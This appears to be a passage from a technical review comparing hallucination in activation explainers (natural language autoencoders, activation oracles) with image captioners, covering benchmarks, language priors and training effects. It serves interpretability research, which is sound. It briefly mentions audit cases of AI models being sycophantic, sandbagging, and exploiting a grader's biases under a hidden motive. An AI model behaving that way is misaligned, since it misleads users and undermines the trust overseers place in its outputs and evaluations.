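Lek and colleagues applied their judges to the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Classification here means the average accuracy on the questions about the source text.

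| Target model | Classification | Suffix selection | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

At least three-quarters of the assessed claims were false or unsupported, and these claims filled more than half of the text. Yet the utility judge, which saw only the explanations, picked the right continuation out of ten almost every time. (In the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, assertion risk rose during training, though much less with a modified method called Flow-NLA.)

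The two results are compatible because identifying a text is easier than describing it correctly. Someone who read the Jonn Hart excerpt could probably find the matching continuation among nine unrelated ones, even though every name in the excerpt is wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about choosing between rival accounts of what a model is doing. An explanation with false claims can still lead a reader to the right account if its true claims distinguish that account from its rivals.

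Šekrst and Geld (2026) apply this argument to the reconstructor in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and a sentence can provide that even if it describes the activation wrongly. Successful reconstruction is therefore not evidence that any particular claim is true.

Which of these abilities an NLA needs depends on the task. Sorting thousands of transcripts by subject requires only identification. An auditor who wants to report that a model had a specific intention needs that individual claim to be right, and the utility scores provide little evidence of that.

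### Themes, names and quotations

Some kinds of claim are more reliable than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims. Haiku judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. In the passage about Korean historical records, a claim could concern:

- a theme, such as records of the Joseon dynasty
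- a name, such as a historical figure called Jungjong
- a detail, such as an alleged quotation

The text supported the explanations' themes more often than their specific details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text, such as the one about the royal chronicle, which was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and treating individual claims with suspicion.

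That advice is sensible, but claims about themes are right more often partly because they are easier to guess. "The text is about Korean history" is true of far more texts than "the text mentions Jungjong", so an explainer can get it right with little information from the activation. A higher success rate for themes does not by itself show that the verbalizer decodes themes better than names. Testing that would require claims of different kinds that are equally hard to guess.

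Errors related to the text's topic are also the hardest for a reader to notice. A reader would discard a mention of a football club in an explanation of a text about Joseon, but the name of a real Joseon chronicle would look right even if the text never mentioned it. Captioners make similar errors, and POPE's adversarial questions test for them.

Haiku also put some claims in the wrong category. The analysis covers only claims about the input text, so it doesn't measure how often the NLA is right about the target model's own reasoning.

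### Separate scores for hallucination and vagueness

An Activation Oracle answers a question instead of writing a free description, so it can fail by giving an evasive answer. If a user asks why a model is about to change its approach, the oracle might answer that the model is reconsidering its approach, which is hard to fault but tells the user almost nothing.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, introduced AObench, a set of eleven tests that includes separate scores for this and for hallucination. The vagueness score comes from one test, in which a language model judges whether the oracle's description of the target model's reasoning is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to prove wrong. The hallucination score averages four tests:

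1. whether the answer invents details that the context does not support
2. whether the oracle gets the subject of the problem right
3. whether it notices that the target model lacks a key piece of information
4. whether it can name the numbers in an arithmetic problem from the activations

Higher is better on both scores. Over a series of training changes, including new question-and-answer data, the hallucination score rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The vagueness score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, where 0 is chance level.

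The hallucination score is useful for comparing oracles on the same tests, but it is not comparable to an NLA's assertion risk. The third and fourth tests measure whether the oracle can find particular information, and an oracle can fail them either by inventing things or by being unable to find the information. A score of 84.6% therefore does not mean that 15.4% of the oracle's claims are false.

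The two AObench scores also affect each other. At one stage, new training data made the oracle's answers more specific, and hallucination appeared to get worse. Bauer and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can catch a false claim only if the oracle makes a definite one. The same thing happens when a captioner writes longer captions that name more objects. An evaluator who looked only at the hallucination score might have rejected the better training data.

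Bauer and colleagues report that their language model judges gave noisy verdicts on open-ended answers and had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, even with an explicit rubric. They advise researchers to personally read every new oracle's answers in addition to running the benchmark.

### Oracles that answer "No" by default

Yes-or-no questions avoid the need for a judge, but a model may favor one answer regardless of the question, a problem captioning researchers will recognize. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question was. On one task, the oracle had to detect from activations whether the target model was being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear), and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance.

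The probabilities behind the answers were more informative. Suppose the oracle gives "Yes" probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 in two sycophantic cases, and 0.2 and 0.1 in two honest ones. "No" is the likelier answer all four times, so accuracy is 50%. But the sycophantic cases have the two highest probabilities, and a cutoff of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would classify every case correctly.

The standard measure of such a ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the sycophancy task, the oracle's AUC was 0.83, and it changed less than accuracy did when Bauer and colleagues reworded the question.

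Captioners have tended to err in the other direction. LLaVA, for example, answered "yes" to nearly every question when Li and colleagues tested it on POPE. Later models are more balanced. By the counts in *CAST* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 274 of 1,500 absent objects on the popular questions and "no" for 140 of 1,500 present ones, so 54% of its answers to those questions were "yes".

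Vision-language models still lean toward "yes", however. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) notes this bias in a wide variety of yes-or-no tasks. *VaPR* (2025) found it in fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on a benchmark of paired images and questions. After preference optimization, the models answered "no" more often than "yes". The default answer thus seems to depend on training, and there is no reason to expect captioners and oracles to have the same one.

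The two fields do share the measurement problem. An evaluator can search a model's written answer for the word "yes" or compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the choice can change the score. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports that it could not verify which method was used for any of the published POPE results it surveyed. For oracles, the gap between 0.50 and 0.83 shows how much this choice can matter.

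A high AUC is of limited help to someone who asks an oracle a question and reads the reply, because choosing a better cutoff requires examples with known answers, and a real audit may have none. An oracle that defaults to "No" when asked whether a model is deceiving its user gives false reassurance, while a default of "Yes" would at least prompt someone to look further.

### When the source text is the wrong reference

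So far, "unsupported by the source text" has stood in for captioning's "absent from the image", but the two are only partly equivalent. If a captioner correctly guesses that there is a mouse beside the keyboard, the caption is still accurate. An explainer, however, is supposed to describe the activation, and a claim can match the source text, the activation, both or neither.

| | In the activation | Not in the activation |
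|---|---|---|
| **In the source text** | Accurate report. Counts as supported. | Lucky guess. Counts as supported. |
| **Not in the source text** | The target model's own plan or inference. Counts as unsupported, or the judge leaves it out. | Confabulation. Counts as unsupported. |

The source text gives the right verdict on accurate reports and confabulations, and can give the wrong one in the other two cases.

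One true report that the text does not support is that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the NLA's explanation to refer to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method succeeded only about half the time, but it is good evidence that the plan was real.

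The source-support judge would treat this plan differently depending on how the explanation words it. "The next line will probably end in 'rabbit'" is a prediction, so the judge would leave it out. But the same explanation also described the text as already containing a line with the word "rabbit". That claim is false, although it carries true information about the plan.

In a second case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer, although nothing in the prompt up to that point suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An auditor who had removed every unsupported claim from the explanations would have lost this clue.

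Lucky guesses are harder to spot because they look like successes. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared explainers with a model that had only the text, on questions such as "What is the currency of the country mentioned?" An explainer they trained with the LatentQA method answered 64% correctly from Llama 3's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama 3 did equally well from the text alone. With Ministral, the text-only model scored 68% and the explainer 61%. Good results on such questions cannot show that an explainer reports anything the target model added to the text.

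In another experiment, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained target models on biographies of made-up people and asked explainers about those people. When each person came from a country where their name is common, the LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, it was right 3% of the time. The explainer had apparently been guessing from the names. If a source text introduced someone with a typically Korean name and then mentioned Korea, a guess of Korea based on the name would count as a supported claim.

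They also reversed the setup, giving the explainer knowledge of invented people whom the target model had never encountered. The explainer answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so chance accounts for some of the correct answers. But an explainer that reported only what the target model knew could not have supplied facts about these people.

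One AObench test addresses this problem by giving the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts. If the oracle relies only on the words, its answers should not change with the context. Bauer and colleagues consider this a relatively clean test, but it shows only whether the oracle uses the context, not whether its answers are correct.

For the released NLAs, plans mislabeled as false claims probably do not account for most of the 76% to 93% assertion risk. Lek and colleagues left out predictions and claims about hidden computation, and a wrong name like Kristopher Ellis is hard to defend as an inference when the text has just given the real name. Still, no one has measured how many of the unsupported claims were true of the activation, or how many of the supported claims were guesses.

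This uncertainty makes a drop in assertion risk ambiguous. The explainer may be reading the activation more accurately, but it may also be guessing better from the topic, or it may have stopped mentioning plans and inferences that the text does not state.

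## Language priors and how the text model fills gaps

Explainers and captioners can both guess well from the topic because a pretrained language model writes their text. The model has learned which words tend to go together, so it can sensibly continue "a kitchen with an oven and a" without a picture. Its language prior is the text it would generate from the prompt and its own previous words, without an image or activation.

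### Separating the prior from the input

Let v be the input (an image or an activation), x the prompt and the words so far, and y a possible next word. The word's log probability splits into two terms:

log p(y | v, x) = log p(y | x) + log [ p(y | v, x) / p(y | x) ]

A word's log probability is the sum of its log probability under the prior and the amount by which the input raises or lowers it. When the input has little effect on any word's log probability, the model produces the word that is most likely under the prior.

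Suppose a captioner is describing a kitchen that has a toaster but no fridge. Without the image, it gives "fridge" a probability of 0.40 and "toaster" 0.05. With the image, those become 0.20 and 0.10. The image shifts the odds toward "toaster" by a factor of 4, but the prior odds were 8 to 1 for "fridge", so "fridge" is still twice as likely.

The second term can be small for two reasons. The image encoder's output may contain little information about the toaster, in which case relying on the prior is reasonable. Or the output may contain that information, but the language model gives it too little weight. A better encoder would help in the first case but not much in the second.

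### Errors that fit the text better than the image

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioners' errors with the predictions of two simpler models: an image model that predicted objects from the image alone, and a language model that predicted the next word from the previous words alone. In one example, a captioner mentioned a fork that wasn't in the image. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork".

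The score for how well an error fits the language model is 1/R, where R is the wrong word's rank among that model's predictions. A wrong word such as "fork" scores 1 if it is the model's top prediction, and a word in tenth place scores 0.1. Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors that fit the language model.

Many such errors involve objects that often occur together. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a captioner that adds a computer to an office without one. POPE's adversarial questions exploit the same tendency. But co-occurrence alone doesn't show that the language model is at fault. Keyboards and mice appear together in training images as well as in text, so the parts that process images could have learned the association too.

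Ren and colleagues tried to settle this by testing LLaVA-1.5's image encoder separately from its language model. They took POPE questions that the full model had answered wrongly and gave the images to the encoder alone. The encoder comes from CLIP, which also turns text into vectors, so they could compare each image with the phrase "A photo of a [object]" and treat high similarity as a sign that the object was present. This test was right 83% of the time. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucination comes mainly from the language model.

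The 83% is weaker evidence than it looks. The test's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%. If these figures treat present objects as the positive cases, as POPE does, the object was present in about 82% of the questions. In that case, most of the errors were objects that LLaVA had missed, and always answering "present" would have been right about 82% of the time. The encoder test then rejected only about 15% of the absent objects, which are the actual hallucinations.

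Their second experiment is more informative. It compared LLaVA's word probabilities when given the image with those of its language model when given only the text. The difference (measured as KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities) averaged 1.20 for answers without hallucinations and 0.46 for answers with them. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model gives the number as "seven" with or without the picture. So the image had less influence when the model was wrong, but this doesn't show whether the encoder supplied too little information or the language model underused it.

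### The prior gains weight in longer captions

Favero, Zancato and colleagues, in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, made a similar comparison at every point in a caption. They calculated the distance between the next-word probabilities with the image (p) and without it (q):

H(p, q) = √( ½ · Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The sum runs over all possible next words. H is 0 when the image makes no difference and 1 when the two sets of probabilities have no words in common. In LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs, H fell as the caption grew. Invented objects were rare near the start and more common later, as Wang and colleagues also found with AMBER.

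Favero and colleagues describe this as a fading memory. In their model, the log probabilities at token t are a mixture of l\*, which uses the image fully, and l₀, which doesn't use it at all:

l = γₜ · l\* + (1 − γₜ) · l₀, with γₜ = e^(−λt)

If λ were 0.02, the image-based part would have a weight of 0.37 after 50 tokens and 0.14 after 100.

H can fall even when the model is not neglecting the image, because the caption so far already carries information that came from it. Once a caption has mentioned a chef, "kitchen" is likely with or without the picture. Favero and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that any language model can complete "Peanut bu". The rise in invented objects may also be partly due to the order of naming, since captioners tend to name the obvious objects first and the small or doubtful ones later. Mistakes can also build on each other, as when an invented oven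 becomes part of x and makes an invented fridge more likely.

### Looking for the prior inside the model

In *FADE*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to find where the language prior arises in LLaVA-1.5. Each layer of its language model has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward networks store factual knowledge. For 50 adversarial POPE questions, Guo and colleagues converted the vectors before and after each module into word scores and calculated how much the module raised the right answer's score relative to the wrong one's.

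| Part of the model | 40 correct answers | 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | +1.7 | −2.0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 16–22 | +8.4 | −3.5 |

Positive numbers indicate a push toward the right answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that attention gathers the visual evidence and that feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 add a language prior that can override this evidence.

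I don't think the table shows that much. Whenever a model answers wrongly, some part of it must have pushed toward the wrong answer, and in ten cases here that part was the feed-forward networks. The same layers also gave the largest push toward correct answers. To show that the push comes from the language prior, one would have to check that it persists without the image.

They also ran a more direct test by weakening the feed-forward output of a single layer. On adversarial questions about COCO images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 85.2%, and it fell slightly on two other image collections. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, with a small loss of coverage. If this layer is a source of the prior, it is probably one of many.

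### Descriptions of images that do not exist

A model with a strong enough prior can describe an image it never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind evaluators often use, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, report similar rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models.

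Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times each: brain scans, chest X-rays, electrocardiograms, pathology slides and skin photographs. The model reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, much more often than normal findings. This is plausibly because people write more about abnormal scans than normal ones. A language prior reflects what people write about, which can differ a lot from what is common in the world.

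On six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. The system that Lee and colleagues built kept about 74%. Some of this accuracy is due to chance, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. But the text of a question can also contain strong clues to the answer. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

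A model's accuracy fell when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess. An evaluator who uses that instruction to measure how well a model can do from the text alone will therefore underestimate it.

A blank image is also an easy test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained models to recognize when they lacked the right picture. The models stopped inventing content for blank images, but they still sometimes did so when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's scan.

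### Explainers that answer "green"

The clearest evidence of a language prior in an explainer comes from Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts activations into the prompt of an unmodified language model. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a target model a short text about a purple broccoli. They then replaced x in the question "The color of x is green or purple?" with the activations at "broccoli", and the explainer still answered "green".

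Across four models, the explainer named the color from the source text 12% to 28% less often when the model strongly favored one color for the object than when it didn't. Llama-3.2-1B's color preferences were only moderately related to how often each color and object occur together in a large text collection (AUC 0.62).

This resembles the invented fork, except that some of the error may already be in the activation. The explainer and the target model are the same model here, so the target model has also learned that broccoli is green, and its activation may represent "purple" less firmly than the source text states it.

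### Answers from the source text or the explainer's own knowledge

An explainer can use the activation and still reveal nothing new about the target model, because it can guess the source text from the activation and then answer from that guess. Researchers call this text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested text inversion by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct source texts from Llama 3's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered questions from the reconstructed texts, without any activations. It averaged 64% accuracy over six topics, the same as the explainer they had trained with the LatentQA method. The explainer was better on athletes' sports (84% compared with 76%) and worse on the countries that foods come from (45% compared with 59%).

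For this test, the reconstruction model had the activations at every token position. With only one activation, the reconstructions were worse, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on about half of the topics. NLAs also read a single activation, which should limit text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their explanations can't reproduce a whole source text, because the texts are longer than the explanations. But the explanations sometimes quote sentences word for word.

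The explainer can also fill gaps from its own knowledge. In the experiment with shuffled biographies, the LatentQA explainer rarely named the country the target model had learned, and its answers fit the original biographies better than the shuffled ones. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues also trained a target model on people whose countries, foods and other details were all made up. The target model learned these details, but the explainer got none of them right.

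They then taught the explainer the same made-up facts. Averaged over six topics, it answered 24% of questions correctly when the target model knew the facts, and 27% when the target model did not. The two tests may not be perfectly matched, but the results show no sign that the target model's knowledge made any difference.

These results concern question-answering explainers on 8-billion-parameter models, and newer training methods may do better. Bauer and colleagues report a substantial improvement on their test, which uses identical words in different contexts.

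### The question as a cue

The question in an oracle's prompt suggests answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions in the style of an Activation Oracle. One test covered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives a worse answer than it could. The oracle had to explain the assistant's behavior in a case about bypassing electronic locks. It answered that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds, an explanation about memorable brand names that had nothing to do with the case.

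A language model can nearly always produce a reason when asked a "why" question. Even simple rewording changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the oracles' narrow training data made both problems worse.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) measured the effect of wording while keeping the activations fixed. An oracle received activations from 16 responses in which a model recommended walking, and had to report what the model was recommending. Some of these activations came from words where the model had already stated its choice.

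| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

The paper treats the third wording as a success and recommends testing every wording on cases with known answers. But the third question names both options, so the result doesn't establish that the oracle found the information in the activations. A coin toss would get 11 or more of the 16 cases right about one time in ten, and an oracle that preferred the word "walk" would get all 16 right. The first question does show that an oracle can miss information that is in the activations.

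Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's statements carry more weight because it isn't asked a question. If an NLA mentions Russian unprompted, the idea can't have come from the user. This is an advantage, but the verbalizer still has a prior, which depends on its fixed instructions and the text it has already written.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, for a series of fine-tuned models that each had a different word for the NLA to find. With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models whose word was something else (counting an explanation if any of four samples used it). Even when "book" is the right word, its appearance is therefore weak evidence that the NLA detected it. A correct word that the NLA rarely uses would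 be much stronger evidence.

The lack of a question also doesn't fully explain why the two kinds of explainer differ. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gave an oracle one generic request instead of specific questions. Readers of the oracle's answers were still somewhat worse at identifying the true account of the target model's behavior than readers of NLA explanations. The two explainers' outputs for the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts, so either they described different parts of the activation or much of their content did not come from it.

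### Swapping the input

A direct way to detect a prior is to change only the input and see whether the answer changes. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image but kept the partial caption. In their example, LLaVA-1.5 continued the caption in nearly the same way for two completely different images.

The researchers prefer replacing an image with a different one to damaging it, because damage leaves too much of the picture intact. Captions of damaged images shared over 30% of their image-related words with captions of the originals, compared with about 0.1% for captions of a different image. Unlike an empty input, a different image is also the kind of input the model normally receives.

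Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran such a check on activations in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their method looks for phrases that a model represents while working out an answer. For example, if a prompt asks for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model should represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". The method generates candidate phrases, then scores each one against the activation.

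For the check, they paired prompts that call for different phrases, combined the candidates from both into one list, and swapped the activations while keeping the list and scoring fixed. The right phrase ranked in the top ten in 61% to 88% of cases with the prompt's own activation, depending on the model, and in 1% to 11% with the other prompt's activation.

The scores clearly depend on the activation. But this method ranks a fixed list, while a free-text explainer is exposed to its prior at every word, so the result doesn't show that NLAs or oracles would pass. The two activations also come from different source texts, and an explainer that relied entirely on text inversion would pass too. Different swaps rule out different explanations:

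| What changes | What stays the same | What an unchanged answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The activation, to one from an unrelated text | The question | The answer came from the question |
| The activation, to one from a similar text | The question and topic | The explainer guessed from the topic |
| The earlier context | The question and the words at the activations | The explainer used only those words |
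| What the target model knows | The question and source text | The explainer used the text or its own knowledge |

Each swap works only if the right answer differs between the two versions. The last swap is the most demanding, and it is the one the explainer with made-up knowledge failed.

### When the explainer shares the target model's expectations

Captioners and explainers have much the same basic problem, in that both can give the usual answer when the input calls for an unusual one. The evidence for this is direct for Patchscopes and LatentQA explainers but more limited for NLAs. No published work seems to have measured whether an NLA relies less on the activation as its explanation gets longer, although the distance that Favero and colleagues used for captions would be easy to calculate for a verbalizer.

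The parallel with image captioning is weakest when the prior is right. A captioner's prior about kitchens has no influence on what is in a photograph, whereas an explainer often starts as a copy of the target model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), for example, treats activations as an additional input modality, much like images, but its oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains. Given a typically Korean name, the target model may well represent Korea, and the copy would guess Korea even without the activation. The answer then describes the activation correctly but provides almost no evidence that the explainer read it.

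Using a different model as the explainer would make its priors less like those of the model it explains, but it can also make the activations harder to read. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to explain Llama 3's activations, its accuracy averaged about 8% over the six topics. Rep2Text and UAV avoid this problem with a trained connector. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest testing explainers on inputs to which the two models respond differently, for instance because one has more recent training data.

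Auditors often want to know how a model departs from what one would expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on the model that exploits a grader's biases, and they started the NLA from that same model. The NLA's training texts did not mention the biases, but its initial weights already contained knowledge of them. When the verbalizer's explanations mentioned the biases, sometimes even for generic prompts, that information could have come from its weights instead of the activation.

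This may not matter for finding the hidden motive, because the target model has the same knowledge. It does matter for claiming that the model was thinking about the biases at a particular moment. The NLA was apparently doing more than recalling, since NLAs for a later layer did not mention the motive, and recall alone gives no obvious reason for the layer to matter. A stronger test would be to give this NLA activations from an ordinary model on the same prompts and count how often it still mentioned the biases.

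## Training targets that ask for more than the input holds

A pretrained language model already has a prior, and further training can teach it to guess more. During training, a captioner or explainer receives an input and a correct answer, and its loss falls as it gives that answer a higher probability. If the answer includes a detail that is missing from the input, the model can lower its loss on that detail only by learning which possibilities are likely.

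### How guessing lowers the loss

Suppose a captioner receives image features that show a distant car but not its color. In the training captions for such pictures, the car is red 70% of the time and blue 30% of the time. If the model gives "red" a probability of r and "blue" a probability of b, its average loss (the cross-entropy, with natural logarithms) is

loss = −0.7 · log r − 0.3 · log b

| What the model learns | "red" | "blue" | No color | Loss |
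|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both colors as equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Match the captions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Nearly always say "red" | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Leave out the color half the time | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.30 |

Suppose a captioning model is trained on photos that don't reveal a car's color, with accurate captions that call the car red 70% of the time and one other color 30% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies. Writing just "a car" would avoid guessing, but it raises the loss because the training captions always name a color. The trained model's probabilities are reasonable, yet it writes "a red car" with no sign of doubt. If it always picks the likelier color, it is wrong 30% of the time, and if it samples from its probabilities, it is wrong 42% of the time.

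The model can lower its loss further by using the words around the gap. If the caption has already mentioned a fire station, the car might be red 95% of the time, and the lowest possible loss falls to 0.20. Training on unsupported details therefore strengthens the language prior.

### Pictures that the encoder confuses

Image encoders lose visible details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of pictures that CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, maps to nearly the same vector (cosine similarity above 0.95). They kept the pairs that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, maps to clearly different vectors (below 0.6). They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences between the pictures in 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

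People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it was right about both pictures, so random guessing would earn 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher than that. A model that can't tell the two pictures apart is likely to score below chance, because it will tend to give the same answer for both and get one wrong.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. The kinds that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, with correlations above 0.7 (across only nine data points). Larger CLIP models with more training data improved on just two kinds, one of which was color and appearance. Mixing DINOv2's features into LLaVA's input improved its answers to the questions, but too large a share made the model worse at following instructions.

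The encoder may lose less than these pairs suggest. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) cites earlier work that traced some of CLIP's apparent weaknesses to pooling a whole image into a single vector. LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch, so its language model may still get different inputs for two pictures with similar pooled vectors.

### Details that the encoder keeps but the model doesn't use

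On more ordinary photographs, missing information seems to explain only a minority of errors. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the color, material or shape of objects. When a model was wrong, they converted its internal vectors for that part of the picture into word scores at each layer and checked whether the right answer ranked above the alternatives (for example, "red" above other colors). The question couldn't influence these vectors, because it comes after the picture in the input. By this test, the vectors contained the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

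The test itself can be wrong, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which the test finds no evidence for the right answer. Let d be the same share after a change that makes the object harder to see, such as blurring it. They assume that when the evidence is truly missing, the test finds nothing at least as often as d. The share of errors with missing evidence is then at most m/d, so

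share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − m/d

The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. As a further check, the researchers increased the models' attention to the relevant object. This corrected errors about twice as often when the test had found evidence as when it had not.

The two sets of results are compatible because an encoder can preserve a car's color and still lose the direction the car faces. Tong and colleagues chose pictures that CLIP confuses, while Veikherman and colleagues asked about properties such as color, which encoders handle fairly well.

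*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) also concludes that models fail to use what their encoders supply, but its evidence is weaker. It covers 83 pictures for which Qwen3-VL's answers hardly changed when the pictures were altered. Simple classifiers on the encoders of six models could tell altered pictures from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, which was 66 to 71 percentage points higher than the share of answers that changed. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a classifier gets 50% by guessing while a model that ignores the picture changes 0% of its answers. A classifier can also detect an alteration without the details that the question is about.

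Training can also produce this neglect. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the standard objective rewards a correct answer however the model reached it, so a model can achieve a low loss without fully using the image. It also gains less from learning to read the image when the surrounding words already predict the answer well. If the features in the car example did show the color, reading it could reduce the loss by up to 0.61 when the odds are 70 to 30, but by only up to 0.20 when the words already make red 95% likely.

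### Captions with too much detail

GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's detailed training captions from lists of objects, without seeing the pictures. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 had not added any objects, but that the lists included some so small, unclear or hidden that even people had trouble finding them. Training on such captions can teach a model to guess, even though the captions are true.

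If the encoder's limits are part of the problem, sharper input should help. Zhai and colleagues tested this with detailed captions of 100 images:

| Resolution (pixels per side) | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Coverage | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 21.7% | 79% | 32.0% | 110 |
| 224 | 19.3% | 74% | 32.8% | 113 |
| 336 | 16.0% | 64% | 33.4% | 109 |

Hallucination fell without a loss of coverage or much change in length. But a sharper picture also gives the model more detail to use when it writes the caption, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training captions.

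A more direct test is to keep the encoder and change the captions. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn each detailed caption into questions, and a vision-language model answer each question several times. If more than 20% of its answers to a question were wrong, they removed that detail from the caption, so "three limousines", for instance, became "vehicles". They then fine-tuned the vision-language model on the edited captions.

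With LLaVA-1.5, the share of claims that contradicted a reference description fell from 47.2% to 33.7%. Captions also shrank from 109 words to 55, and their coverage of the reference description's claims fell from 33.7% to 25.8%. When Yanuka and colleagues instead removed details at random, contradictions fell almost as far, to 34.7%, and the captions were equally short.

They take the remaining difference as evidence that unknown details cause hallucination. It is one percentage point out of a total improvement of 13.5, so most of the gain apparently came from training on less detailed captions of any kind. (Random removal also takes out some of the details the model can't see, which makes the comparison a little unfair to the method.)

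Zhai and colleagues had better evidence from a different change. They ran an object detector on the training pictures and bracketed any object in the captions that the detector missed. After fine-tuning on these captions, LLaVA bracketed some objects in its own captions. Of these, 64% were not in the picture, compared with 17% of the unbracketed objects and 25% of all objects before the change. So the model could learn, at least roughly, which of its objects were guesses, though the original captions had given it no way to express this.

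### Questions that an activation can answer

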